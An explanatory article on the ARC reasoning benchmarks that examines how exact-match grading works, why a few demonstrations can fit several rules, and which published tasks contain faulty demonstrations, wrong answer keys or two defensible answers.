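# Whether Language Models Solve the Intended Task: Ambiguity and Misgrading in ARC and Similar Reasoning Tests

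## What an ARC task asks and how it is graded

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a family of puzzle tests for artificial intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids, each paired with the grid it turns into, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, introduced the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). ARC-AGI-2, a harder version in the same format, followed in 2025, and ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with small interactive games, came out in 2026. The ARC Prize foundation maintains the tests and runs yearly competitions on them.

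Researchers and companies cite ARC scores as evidence that a system can reason about something new. An ARC puzzle never states its rule, and the solver doesn't have to state one either. A program grades the solver's grid only by comparing it with an answer key. A large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) can therefore get full marks using a rule that no designer had in mind. It can also lose the mark when it has found a rule that fits every example, sometimes even the rule the designer intended.

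### One task, cell by cell

Each ARC puzzle, called a *task*, consists of *demonstrations*, which are pairs of an input grid and its output grid, and one or more *test inputs*, for which the solver must produce the output. Chollet's original tasks have 3.3 demonstrations on average and usually one test input. A grid can be any size from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30, and every cell holds one of ten symbols. People see the symbols as colours, but the files store them as the digits 0 to 9, and a language model usually receives these digits as text, row by row.

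ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a toy task small enough to print in full. A slash separates the top row from the bottom row:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Demonstration 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | 8 8 / 8 8 (answer key) |

A human reader treats 0 as empty space, sees one coloured cell in each input, and concludes that the colour fills the grid. This is presumably the *intended rule*, the one the designer had in mind. It produces a grid of 8s.

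Real tasks are larger and odder. In one of Chollet's tasks, the solver completes a symmetrical pattern. In another, it draws a diagonal line that bounces off a red obstacle, and in a third, it finds the most common object. The tasks don't specify the output's size, so the solver has to choose the height and width as well as the contents of every cell.

### What the solver should already know

Three examples alone cannot determine a rule. Chollet relied on the solver and designer sharing some background knowledge, which he called *priors*, and he listed these so that people and machines would start with the same knowledge. He kept them close to what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, quantities and space that humans seem to have from birth or soon after. The test excludes knowledge that people learn later, such as language.

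The longest part of the list concerns objects. A solver should be able to divide a grid into objects, recognise an object when noise or another object partly hides it, and expect objects to affect one another by touching. The number priors cover counting, sorting by size, comparing quantities, and simple addition and subtraction, and nearly all quantities are below about ten. The geometry priors cover lines, rectangles, symmetries, rotations, changes of scale, copying, and the difference between inside and outside. Chollet also listed goal-directedness, which means viewing the input and output as the start and end of a purposeful process, though he thought solvers might manage without it.

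These priors greatly reduce the possible interpretations of a task, but they can leave more than one. According to Chollet, a solver may group cells into objects by whether they touch or by whether they share a colour. A red square touching a blue square is one object by the first criterion and two by the second, and the solver can tell which criterion the designer intended only from the demonstrations.

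A preference for simple rules is not on the list, although a solver plainly needs something of the kind, because an endless supply of contrived rules will fit any three examples. Chollet was in fact wary of leaning on simplicity. In the same paper he defined the *generalization difficulty* of a task, which in slightly simplified form is

GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

Here S is the shortest program that does well enough on the new cases, and T is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training cases. H(S), the information in S, is the length of the shortest program that outputs S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that outputs S when given T. If the simplest rule that fits the training cases also handles the new ones, GD is zero, and in Chollet's view the task involves no real generalization.

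Chollet gave a small example with points on a number line. Suppose −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on a third point, −0.1, which is labeled "true". A longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearest one gets the third point right. So picking the simplest rule that fits will solve the earlier toy task, but Chollet's definition doesn't guarantee that it will solve the others.

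### How the grade comes about

ARC uses *exact-match grading*, in which an answer is correct only if its dimensions and every cell match the answer key. A 20 by 20 grid with one wrong cell gets no credit. Some teams also track the percentage of correct cells, which ARC Prize mentions in its guide as an extra indicator of progress. In Chollet's original scheme, a task with two or three test inputs counted as solved only if the solver got all of them right, and the score was the fraction of tasks solved.

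Solvers get more than one attempt, and a task counts as solved if any attempt is right. This is usually called *pass@k*, where k is the number of attempts. Chollet allowed three. ARC Prize's competitions allow two, which leaves some room for slips and slightly ambiguous tasks.

Exact matching makes luck a poor explanation of success. The median ARC grid is 9 cells high and 10 wide, and a grid of that size can be filled with ten symbols in 10^90 ways. A solver that uses the overlap between input and output has far fewer options to choose from, but it still won't guess right on task after task. A run of right answers is therefore good evidence that the solver has some systematic procedure for producing the designer's grids, but it doesn't show which procedure.

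### Performance and competence

*Performance* is the score a solver gets, and *competence* is the general ability that the score is meant to measure. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, illustrated how the two can differ with an ARC task that calls for counting and the notion of "greater than". They pointed out that solving this task doesn't show that a solver could handle counting elsewhere, because it may have used another strategy that happened to work on this instance.

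The best program in the 2020 ARC competition searched through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations until it found a sequence that turned the demonstration inputs into the demonstration outputs. Such a search could find a sequence that fits the demonstrations but differs from the rule the designer intended. It favours the designer's rule only to the extent that the people who wrote the operations and ordered the search had similar ideas to the designer's.

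Moskvichev and colleagues built ConceptARC, a simpler test in the ARC format, to measure competence more directly. It is organised around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "count" and "extend to boundary". Each concept has ten tasks that vary it in different ways, and each task has three test inputs, for 480 inputs in all. A solver that succeeds on most of the variations probably understands the concept. In their 2023 tests, which allowed three guesses per test input, humans scored between 83% and 97% depending on the concept, while OpenAI's GPT-4 scored between 3% and 33%.

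Variation only partly solves the problem. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested three newer reasoning models on ConceptARC and examined both the grids they produced and the rules they wrote in words. It found that scores could overestimate the models' grasp of the humanlike concepts the test targets.

### Six ways a grade can come out

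It helps to separate the solver's *reading*, meaning the rule it actually works from, from the mark it receives. Besides the intended rule there are two possibilities. An *unintended rule* fits all the demonstrations without being the one the designer had in mind. An *incorrect rule* fails on at least one demonstration. Either can earn a right or a wrong mark, and so can the intended rule. The toy task is enough to produce all six cases:

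| The solver's rule | Marked right | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Floods the grid with the one colour present: all 8s | Has the same rule but gets a cell wrong, or meets a faulty answer key |
| Unintended | "Fill the grid with the highest digit": all 8s | "Fill the grid with the highest digit in the left column": all 0s |
| Incorrect | "Fill the grid with the highest digit in the bottom row": all 8s, though it fails demonstration 1 | "Fill the row that holds the coloured cell": 0 0 / 8 8 |

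The left-column rule fits all three demonstrations because the coloured cell happens to be on the left in each of them and is on the right only in the test input. Few people would defend that rule. In an *ambiguous task*, the demonstrations fit two or more reasonable rules that give different answers on the test input. No formula determines whether a rule is reasonable, so the judgement depends on what people with the shared priors would accept.

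*Misgrading* can mean two different things here. The first is marking an answer wrong when a sensible person could defend it, either because the answer key contains a mistake or because the task is ambiguous. Designers can fix this by correcting the key, accepting both answers, or adding a demonstration. In the toy task, one more example with the coloured cell on the right would eliminate the left-column rule.

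The other is a fault in the inference. The grid matches the key, so the mark is accurate, but someone wrongly concludes from it that the solver used the intended rule. Correcting the key doesn't help here, and the evaluator needs further evidence about which rule the solver used. A new test input with the coloured cell in the top row would immediately expose the bottom-row rule. The highest-digit rule is much harder to catch, because it agrees with the intended rule on every grid that has one coloured cell on a background of 0s. The two rules give different answers only if someone changes the digits, for example by writing the background as 9. ARC Prize treats the pairing of digits with colours as arbitrary, so that change should not affect a solver that uses the intended rule.

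People can also read too much into an answer being marked wrong. A model that works out the intended rule but miscopies one cell correctly scores zero under exact matching, but that score is weak evidence that it failed to understand the task.

### Scores in December 2026

For several years these distinctions made little practical difference, because machines failed most of the tasks. The winner of the 2020 competition solved 21% of the hidden tasks. That changed in December 2024, when OpenAI's experimental o3-preview model scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87% with more computing power, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 72.08% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

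The competition on ARC-AGI-2 is stricter. Entries run without internet access on limited hardware, and the final ranking depends on 120 tasks that ARC Prize keeps private so that nobody can train a model on them. The 2025 round drew 1,455 teams, and the top score was 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A year later the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Faisal also reports that four teams scored above 85%, the competition's target.

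Both kinds of misgrading matter more when scores are this high. A score of 91.25% on 120 tasks leaves the equivalent of about ten and a half unsolved. Suppose, for illustration, that three of the 120 had a faulty key or a second defensible answer. Those three could make up more than a quarter of the tasks marked wrong for Chen's system, but only about 3% of the roughly 91 marked wrong for a system scoring 24%.

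For the hundred or more tasks marked right, keeping them private guards against a system having memorised the answers, but it doesn't show which rules the system used. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading entry, built on an open-source language model, that scored 87.22 on the competition's public leaderboard. Several agents independently write and test small programs that transform the grids, and another component then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers. Running a program on the demonstrations is a good way to catch an incorrect rule, because the output won't match, but it can't catch an unintended rule, which by definition matches every demonstration.

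## Why a few examples fit more than one rule

Before the first demonstration, any rule that turns grids into grids is possible, and each demonstration eliminates the rules that get it wrong. More than one rule always remains, because the demonstrations cover only a handful of grids and a rule has to give an output for every possible grid.

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a task with three demonstrations in which every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. In the first two demonstrations, the least common shape is also the rightmost. A solver who saw only those two could just as reasonably conclude that the rightmost shape turns red, and only the third demonstration rules this out. Even so, the most common wrong answer people gave is the one the "rightmost" rule produces.

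### Fitting rules and their weights

A few demonstrations leave a very large number of possible rules. Suppose that every input and output is a 2 by 2 grid. With ten symbols there are 10,000 such grids, and in the broadest sense a rule is a table that lists an output for each one. Three demonstrations fill in three rows of the table. The other 9,997 rows, including the one for the test input, can hold any grid, so each of the 10,000 possible answers appears in the same number of tables that fit the demonstrations. A solver that treated all of these tables as equally likely would learn nothing from the demonstrations about the correct output for the test input, and a fourth or a tenth demonstration wouldn't help.

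A solver therefore has to prefer some rules to others before it sees the task. Some of these preferences are common ground. Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, point to a tacit understanding that people should be able to put the rule into ordinary language and understand it. That disposes of nearly all the tables. For the rules that remain, let the *prior weight* of a rule be a number for how seriously the solver takes it before seeing any demonstration, and let F be the set of rules that reproduce every demonstration. The probability of an answer y is then

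P(y) = (total weight of the rules in F that turn the test input into y) / (total weight of all the rules in F)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given evidence, in the special case where a candidate rule either reproduces a demonstration or doesn't.

A task is ambiguous when at least two rules in F turn the test input into different grids and both rules have substantial weight. Some real ARC tasks have two answers for this reason. The number of rules in F doesn't matter by itself, because even if a million rules fit, a grid has probability 1 when they all produce it. The weights depend on the solver, so two solvers can reason correctly from the same demonstrations and still arrive at different grids. The answer key contains the grid that someone with the designer's weights would give.

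People don't follow the formula exactly. It gives the same result whatever order the demonstrations come in, but LeGris and colleagues found an effect of order in human errors on ARC-AGI-1. Many wrong answers matched a rule that fits some demonstrations and fails others. On the public training tasks, 41% of these rules fit the first demonstration or first few on the screen, while 17% fit the last or last few. The data are compatible with two explanations. People may settle on an idea early and stop checking, or designers may tend to put the simple examples first, so that a rule that overlooks a later complication automatically fits the early ones.

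A solver can also answer without writing down its rule. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of one small language model on ARC-style puzzles. One version writes a Python program that can be run on the demonstrations and then on the test input. The other produces the answer grid directly. The direct version is also more likely to produce some grids than others, so the formula can still describe its outputs. But it leaves no program to run on the demonstrations, so nobody can check whether the rule it follows, if any, belongs in F.

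### Four rules for one small task

The formula is easy to try on the toy task from ARC Prize's guide, in which the one coloured cell fills the grid with its colour. The four rules below fit all three demonstrations, and their weights are made up. The last two columns give each rule's answer on the test input and on a grid that isn't in the task.

| Fill the grid with ... | Weight | 0 0 / 0 8 | 9 9 / 9 2 |
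|---|---|---|---|
| the rarest colour | 0.5 | all 8s | all 2s |
| the largest number | 0.3 | all 8s | all 9s |
| the sum of the cells | 0.1 | all 8s | 29, which is not a colour |
| the largest number in the left column | 0.1 | all 0s | all 9s |

On the real test input, the rules that answer 8 have a combined weight of 0.9, so the grid of 8s has probability 0.9. One of these rules is about rarity, another about size and another about arithmetic, but these differences don't affect the grade. On the other grid, the same weights give 0.5 for 2s and 0.4 for 9s, and the remaining 0.1 belongs to a rule that has no legal answer. The demonstrations and the solver are the same in both cases, so the ambiguity depends on whether the rules happen to agree on the test input.

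For 9 9 / 9 2, the solver's best single guess is the grid of 2s, which is correct with probability 0.5. A second attempt lets it submit the grid of 9s as well, raising its chance of success to 0.9.

Only a solver that receives the grid as digits would consider adding the colours up or asking which is largest. But examples can also fit more than one rule when the rules have nothing to do with digits. Ma and Anand (2026) found this in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, when they set out to teach language models to write two-step grid programs from three example pairs. One of their programs rotates the grid by a half turn and then paints the top-left cell in the background colour. If that cell already has the background colour after the turn, the painting changes nothing, and a half turn alone explains the example equally well. An evaluator who saw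 only such examples couldn't tell whether a model had noticed the second step.

Ma and Anand distinguish this ambiguity from a harmless case that looks similar. A vertical flip followed by a horizontal flip gives the same result as a half turn on every possible grid. These are two descriptions of one rule, so examples cannot and need not distinguish between them.

To find examples that separate different rules, they ran each program on 29 awkward grids, such as checkerboards, diagonals and grids of extreme dimensions, and picked the three pairs that ruled out the most one-step programs. After training on 100 two-step programs with pairs chosen this way, along with 450 one-step programs, the model Qwen3-8B solved about 16% of new two-step tasks within 64 attempts. With carelessly chosen pairs for the same sort of programs, it solved about 7%, probably because such pairs reward a model for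 stopping at a shorter program that also fits.

### The appeal to simplicity

The obvious way to set the weights is to favour simple rules. In the standard mathematical version, a rule whose shortest description takes L bits gets the weight 2^−L, so each additional bit halves the weight. Contrived rules get almost no weight because they need long descriptions.

Some ARC solvers consist of little more than this idea and a way of searching. The system in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) learns only from the puzzle in front of it, and tries to solve the puzzle by compressing it into as short a program as possible. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a solver without a neural network. It searches for the programs that best compress the demonstrations and returns an approximate probability distribution over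 answers, much like the formula above. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, using about 30 seconds of processor time per task. That is respectable for a program with no training, but we can't determine from the score whether it failed the other tasks because of its search or its preference for short programs.

Chollet's definition of generalization difficulty allows for tasks on which the simplest rule that fits the examples is wrong. A more basic problem is that we can't say which rule is shortest until we choose a language to write the rules in.

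Whether the rarest-colour rule or the largest-number rule is simpler depends on the language in which a solver writes its rules. In Python, if `cells` is the list of the four digits, the largest is `max(cells)`, which is 10 characters long, and the rarest is `min(cells, key=cells.count)`, which is 27. In arc-dsl, a programming language that Michael Hodel designed for ARC tasks, the rarest colour of a grid `I` is `leastcolor(I)`, which is only 13 characters because Hodel thought it useful enough to make it a basic operation. The largest number is `maximum(palette(I))`, which is 19. Even if each character counted as only one bit, the Python solver would give the largest-number rule about 130,000 times the weight of the rarest-colour rule, while the arc-dsl solver would favour the rarest-colour rule by 64 to 1. Given the grid 9 9 / 9 2, the Python solver would answer with 9s and the arc-dsl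 solver with 2s, although both would be picking the simplest rule in their own language.

A language can also favour some rules over others by changing what a rule is about. In *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025), a program is a set of rules, each with a condition that selects objects and an operation that turns one object into another, for instance by recolouring it. "Recolour the small object" is short in such a language, but a sum over cells would be awkward to write, and a solver using the language would rarely consider it.

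A theorem limits how much the choice of programming language can change the length of a rule. A program written in one general-purpose language can run in any other with a translator, so switching languages adds at most the translator's length, whatever the rule. This fixed addition hardly matters for a large body of data. But an ARC task has about three small demonstrations, and the translator may well be longer than every rule under consideration, so the theorem doesn't help identify the simplest rule.

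The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word. Something is *grue* if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Goodman argued that "grue" seems more complicated than "green", because its definition mentions a date, only if you start with "green" and "blue". He used a second word, *bleen*, for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", so "green" would seem the more complicated word to them.

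The toy task also allows a rule like grue: "fill the grid with the colour of the coloured cell, unless that colour is 8, in which case use 0." No demonstration contains an 8, so the rule fits all of them, but it gives the wrong answer on the test input. We dismiss it because it takes longer to state in our language. Goodman thought we are entitled to prefer "green" to "grue" because people have long used "green" to make predictions, which is a fact about our habits and not about emeralds. Chollet's list of priors plays a similar role in ARC. It shows that people who share those priors will tend to arrive at the designer's rule, but not that the rule is right in some absolute sense.

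Letter-string puzzles show that people don't simply choose the shortest description either. Douglas Hofstadter devised these puzzles for Copycat, a program he developed in the 1980s with Melanie Mitchell, who later worked on ConceptARC. In one puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to change ijk in the same way. Most people answer ijl, using the rule "move the last letter one step along the alphabet". The rule "replace the last letter with d" fits the example equally well and gives ijd. This rule is arguably simpler because it doesn't require the idea of alphabetical order, but people find it literal-minded. They see the d in abd as the successor of c, so a rule that includes this relation seems to them to describe the change better.

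On harder puzzles, people settle for the literal kind of rule fairly often. LeGris and colleagues collected wrong answers to ARC-AGI-1 tasks from more than a thousand people and looked for programs that would produce them. They started from a program for the intended rule, had a language model propose changes to a few lines, and kept the versions whose output matched the person's answer. In about 45% of the errors they could reproduce on the training tasks, the most likely fault was applying the right operation to the wrong feature. This category includes using a fixed colour where the intended rule requires working the colour out.

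The programs for the wrong answers were also shorter than the intended ones, by 19% on average on the training tasks. Applying the same procedure to correct answers shortened the programs by only 5%, so the editing itself doesn't explain most of the difference. Language models showed the same tendency, more strongly at lower reasoning effort. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the programs for wrong answers were 29% shorter than those for correct answers at low effort and 19% shorter at high effort. As LeGris and colleagues acknowledge, these figures depend on the language used, arc-dsl, and on one particular way of writing each intended rule. Still, a solver that picks the simplest rule that seems to work will sometimes settle on a simpler one than the designer intended.

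### Programs that fit every demonstration and still fail

When a solver writes its rules as programs, anyone can run them to measure how often a rule that fits the examples gives the wrong answer. The best figure comes from Li and colleagues, whose model wrote up to 2,048 programs for each of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. About 9% of the programs that reproduced every demonstration gave a wrong grid for the test input.

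That rate is low enough to explain why checking programs against the demonstrations works so well, but it would probably be higher across all tasks. A task counts only if the model found at least one fitting program, and with this setup the model solved fewer than one task in five. The tasks it could manage presumably had simpler rules, with less room for a plausible alternative. The figure is also two years old and comes from a model with 8 billion parameters, so it's a poor guide to the rate for a current system on ARC-AGI-2.

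One of the failing programs that Li and colleagues print recolours a purple shape according to its number of purple cells: yellow for up to 10, green for 11 to 20, red for 21 to 30 and orange beyond that. It also deletes a blue figure in the same grid without using it for anything. This lookup table happens to match the examples but isn't a plausible reading of the puzzle. Another program turns every 5 by 5 block of a single colour yellow, a rule that a person might conceivably have proposed. In a third, the opening comment describes restoring a repeating pattern hidden behind black squares, which sounds very much like what a designer would have meant, but the code still produces the wrong grid. The 9% therefore can't serve as an estimate of how many ARC tasks are ambiguous, because it includes contrived rules, reasonable rules and faulty attempts to carry out a good idea.

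LeGris and colleagues asked how many wrong answers come from a rule that fits all the examples. Such rules accounted for 1.7% of the human errors they could reproduce. For language models, they compared errors on 56 tasks on which both people and models had made mistakes. Rules that fit all the examples accounted for 3.0% of the reproduced errors of GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, which got 25% of its answers right overall, and 6.7% of those of Qwen3.5-27B, which got 81% right.

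These percentages are shares of wrong answers, so they don't conflict with Li's 9%, which is a share of fitting programs. They may well be too low, because the method reproduced only about half of the errors. It replaces lines but never adds any, so it will tend to miss rules more elaborate than the intended one. The percentages could also be too high, because the method can find a fitting program for an answer that the solver reached in some other way.

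A stronger model makes fewer mistakes overall, and the mistakes that disappear are largely ones that a check against the demonstrations would have caught. The check would therefore miss a larger share of the mistakes that remain. That share is still small in these results, since most of the stronger model's wrong answers came from rules that fail at least one demonstration or from programs that fit none.

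When several programs fit the demonstrations, a solver has only its priors to choose between them. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) concludes from the early ARC competitions that "search can compensate for weak learned priors", but this applies only to finding a program that fits, not to choosing between programs that do.

In their first experiments, Li and colleagues picked a fitting program at random. Later they ran all the fitting programs on the test input and submitted the two most common grids. How often the model writes a program serves as that program's weight in the formula, and the vote selects the answers with the largest share. Among the tasks where some fitting programs failed, the majority was right in about half, so voting would fix those. In the other half, voting reliably fails where a random pick would sometimes be right, unless the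 correct grid comes second and the solver has another attempt.

The agents in Frieder's competition entry work in separate workspaces, which keeps one agent's early mistake from spreading to the others. But they all run on the same language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, so they start with much the same biases toward certain rules. If those biases favor an unintended rule over the designer's, several agents may arrive at it independently, and their agreement will look like confirmation that the rule is correct.

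## Tasks with mistakes or with two defensible answers

Most of the competing rules discussed so far were invented by people or written by models. Finding out how many published tasks have two good answers, or a plain mistake, requires solving them. Malcolm Sharpe (2024), in *Public eval set*, worked through all 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 between 17 June and 3 July 2024, originally to measure how well a person could do. He used the online editor ARCreate Playground and posted his notes on GitHub, which also hosts the task files.

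Sharpe found faults in 28 tasks (7.0%). Sixteen contain mistakes that he thought a solver could work around, eight are ambiguous, and five (1.3%) have answer keys that he couldn't match or believed to be wrong. One task, a8610ef7, is in two of these groups. He had a workable idea for every task, so he estimated the best possible human score at between 93.0% and 98.8%, depending on how much the faults hinder solvers.

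### Mistakes in the demonstrations

In 14 of the 16 tasks with mistakes that a solver could work around, the mistake is in a demonstration. For example, a red shape has two extra cells, or an orange diagonal stops too early. In d2acf2cb, one demonstration has its input and output swapped. The other two tasks have an odd test input, such as one with stray red cells inside two rings.

Sharpe still produced the accepted answer for 15 of the 16. A person who sees a rule work everywhere except in two cells will usually decide that those cells are wrong.

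One wrong cell in a demonstration makes a program search reject the designer's rule, because the rule no longer reproduces that demonstration exactly. The search then finds either no program or a contrived one that also reproduces the mistake. A model that writes the answer grid directly may do better, since it doesn't have to account for the wrong cell.

### Mistakes in the answer key

A wrong key does more damage, because understanding the task better doesn't help. The clearest case on Sharpe's list is 50f325b5. One corner of its second demonstration shows that a mirrored copy of a certain shape doesn't count, but the answer key includes a mirrored copy. A solver who noticed the corner would score zero, and a solver who overlooked it would get the mark. (One could also say that the key is right and the demonstration is wrong. The two contradict each other, and only the designer knows which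 one is the slip.)

The evidence for the other four is weaker. Sharpe suspected errors when the editor rejected his answers, but he hadn't checked the files. He described three of the four as easy, and a GitHub user, nblaxall, solved each of those three on the first attempt on 19 July. The user wondered whether Sharpe had made mistakes after so many puzzles, then decided that somebody had probably repaired the tasks in the meantime. Another user, neoneye, thought the Playground was showing old copies. Contributors had made many repairs around May and June 2024, before the ARC Prize competition launched, and the faults neoneye looked up seemed to be gone.

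If we drop those three tasks, two of the five remain, which is 0.5% of the set. Some of the smaller mistakes were real, though. According to Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes GitHub reports, other people had already reported dd2401ed and e1d2900e when Sharpe posted his list. Both reports were still open about five months later, although that doesn't prove the files were still wrong. Someone had also found ac0c5833, another task on Sharpe's list, in both the training set and the evaluation set.

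The 7.0% therefore describes the copies that Sharpe saw in June 2024. Subtracting it from the score of a model tested later, or on the private tasks, would be a mistake.

### The eight ambiguous tasks

Correcting stray cells does nothing for the tasks that Sharpe considered ambiguous. He needed several tries to get some of them accepted.

| Task | What the demonstrations leave open |
|---|---|
| 0d87d2a6 | Does a rectangle change colour if a line only grazes it? |
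| 310f3251 | What happens to a dot on the top or left edge if one step up and left lands on a black cell? |
| 79fb03f4 | Does a blocked blue path go part of the way if it can't get round the obstacle? |
| f3b10344 | Do rectangles of one colour connect if their centres don't line up? |
| 8fbca751 | Does the solver fill rectangles, or squares of 4 by 4 cells? |
| ad7e01d0 | Is the key colour always grey, or is it the most frequent colour? |
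| b7cb93ac | Which of two interchangeable pieces goes where? |
| b15fca0b | Which path is right when several are equally good? |

In task 8fbca751, filling rectangles and filling 4 by 4 squares both fit every demonstration, because the rectangles shown all measure 4 by 4. On a hypothetical patch 4 cells high and 6 wide, the first rule would fill 24 cells and the second only 16. The rules also give different answers on the real test input, so a careful solver can get no marks for following a rule that fits every demonstration. A demonstration with a rectangle of another size would have ruled out one of the two rules. Task ad7e01d0 has the same weakness, because "grey" and "the most frequent colour" are the same colour in all of its demonstrations.

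Task b7cb93ac has a different problem. Its test input has a green piece and a pink piece that are the same shape once one of them is rotated. Swapping them gives two finished grids that both obey the same rule, so a solver can find the designer's intended rule and still not know which grid is in the key. The demonstrations give no reason to prefer either grid, even if we describe the two as following competing rules, each with its own tie-breaker, such as "put the green piece on the left". A perfect solver has an even chance of matching the key if it gets one attempt, and can submit both grids if it gets two.

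### The grazed rectangle

In task 0d87d2a6, the solver extends blue lines across a grid with red rectangles, and a rectangle turns blue if a line goes through it. In the test input, one line touches a rectangle without going through it, which none of the demonstrations shows.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives this task as one of three examples of public tasks that OpenAI's o3-preview couldn't solve even with the most computing power. The post describes the unsolved tasks as straightforward for humans and invites readers to work out what they have in common. It was published more than five months after Sharpe's list and doesn't mention that this task has two readings. The other two examples, c6e1b8da and b457fec5, aren't on Sharpe's list.

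The o3-preview model may have given a defensible answer and been marked wrong unfairly, but the failing mark alone doesn't show this, because the model could have got some other cell wrong. ARC Prize released the model's attempts with the post, so anyone can compare them with both readings. A few ambiguous tasks also wouldn't explain most of the model's failures. It failed 34 of the 400 public tasks, and Mikel Bober-Irizar, in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, linked its failures mainly to grid size. In several cases the model clearly had the right idea but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size.

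The way o3-preview chose its answers could have made ambiguous tasks harder for it. According to Melanie Mitchell's *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), the system ran up to 1,024 times on each task and returned the most common answer. Suppose each run has a 60% chance of giving one defensible answer and a 40% chance of giving the other, and only the less likely answer is in the key. The system would return the key's answer about a third of the time with six runs, the number used in the cheaper setting, if ties are broken at random, but almost never with 1,024 runs.

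A much smaller system submitted an answer for each reading of what appears to be the same task. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) treated ARC grids as images and trained a network of 18 million parameters on ARC data alone. For each task, the network trains further on the demonstrations, then processes 510 randomly enlarged and shifted versions of the test input and submits the two most common predictions. Hu and colleagues show one task as an example of ambiguity without giving its number, but their description matches 0d87d2a6. In the network's first answer, only the rectangles that a line goes through turn blue, while in its second, a rectangle that a line merely touches turns blue too.

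Hu and colleagues consider both answers plausible and don't say which one is in the key. The grade is the same either way, because one of the two must match if the rest of the grid is right. The network gets credit whether or not it identified what the designer intended, while a solver that committed to one reading would risk being marked wrong.

### What one solver can miss

Sharpe's count of eight is probably too low, because a solver who sees the designer's rule immediately has no reason to look for another. His list doesn't include task 070dd51e, but a month later maxficco (2024) reported trouble with it in *Ambiguous rule for 070dd51e + some questions*.

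The task has two demonstrations, and the solver has to connect dots of the same colour with straight lines. Where a horizontal and a vertical line cross, the vertical one goes on top. The user maxficco instead drew the lines from shortest to longest, so the longest went on top. That rule fits both demonstrations, because the vertical line is also the longer one wherever the order matters, but on the test input it gives a grid that differs from the answer key. Another user reported in February 2025 that he had first come up with the same rule, and identified a cell that it makes red but that is grey in the key.

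The replies to maxficco show how hard it is to settle such a case by argument. One user advised him to look for the simplest solution. Another said to verify a rule by checking whether its output matches the answer. But that check only reveals what the designer intended, not whether the demonstrations were sufficient, which was what maxficco disputed. He more usefully suggested shortening one line in the second demonstration so that the two crossing lines would be the same length and a rule based on length would no longer determine which one goes on top.

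Two people arrived at the longer-line rule independently, so it's hard to dismiss as contrived. But maxficco also asked how a solver could know that green doesn't always go underneath, and he admitted that one could keep coming up with such rules forever. Sharpe's figure depends on which alternative rules a person counts as reasonable, and his list gives only his own opinion.

Moskvichev and colleagues, who designed ConceptARC, also tested 415 people on its tasks and discovered that a small number had test inputs with more than one reasonable solution. In a few other tasks, the correct answer was a copy of the test input, which a program might submit by default and get right without solving the task. A task called Order5 also has a misplaced cell, but a solver that got all three of its test inputs wrong because of this error would lose only 0.6 percentage points.

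Results from larger groups of solvers can limit how many keys could be impossible. In *H-ARC* (2024), 1,729 online workers tried five tasks each from the public sets of ARC-AGI-1, and 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one person. That leaves about five unsolved in each set of 400. Sharpe also had five tasks in his worst group, but there is no evidence that they are the same ones, and a task that nobody solved may just be difficult. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the 100 private tasks and together solved all of them. Neither result rules out ambiguity, since a person can solve an ambiguous task by happening to share the designer's reading.

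### ARC-AGI-2

The newer test had more checking from the start. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the technical paper on that version, reports that each task was solved by at least two of the two to ten members of the public who tried it. Two more testers worked through all the evaluation tasks. These checks would probably catch an impossible answer key, but they could miss an ambiguous task.

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, an online essay, calculates that the average human tester solved at most 53% of the semi-private tasks, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. This could be because the tasks are hard, which the essay considers more likely, or because many of them have two or three equally good answers, in which case even an ideal solver would get only a half or a third of those right.

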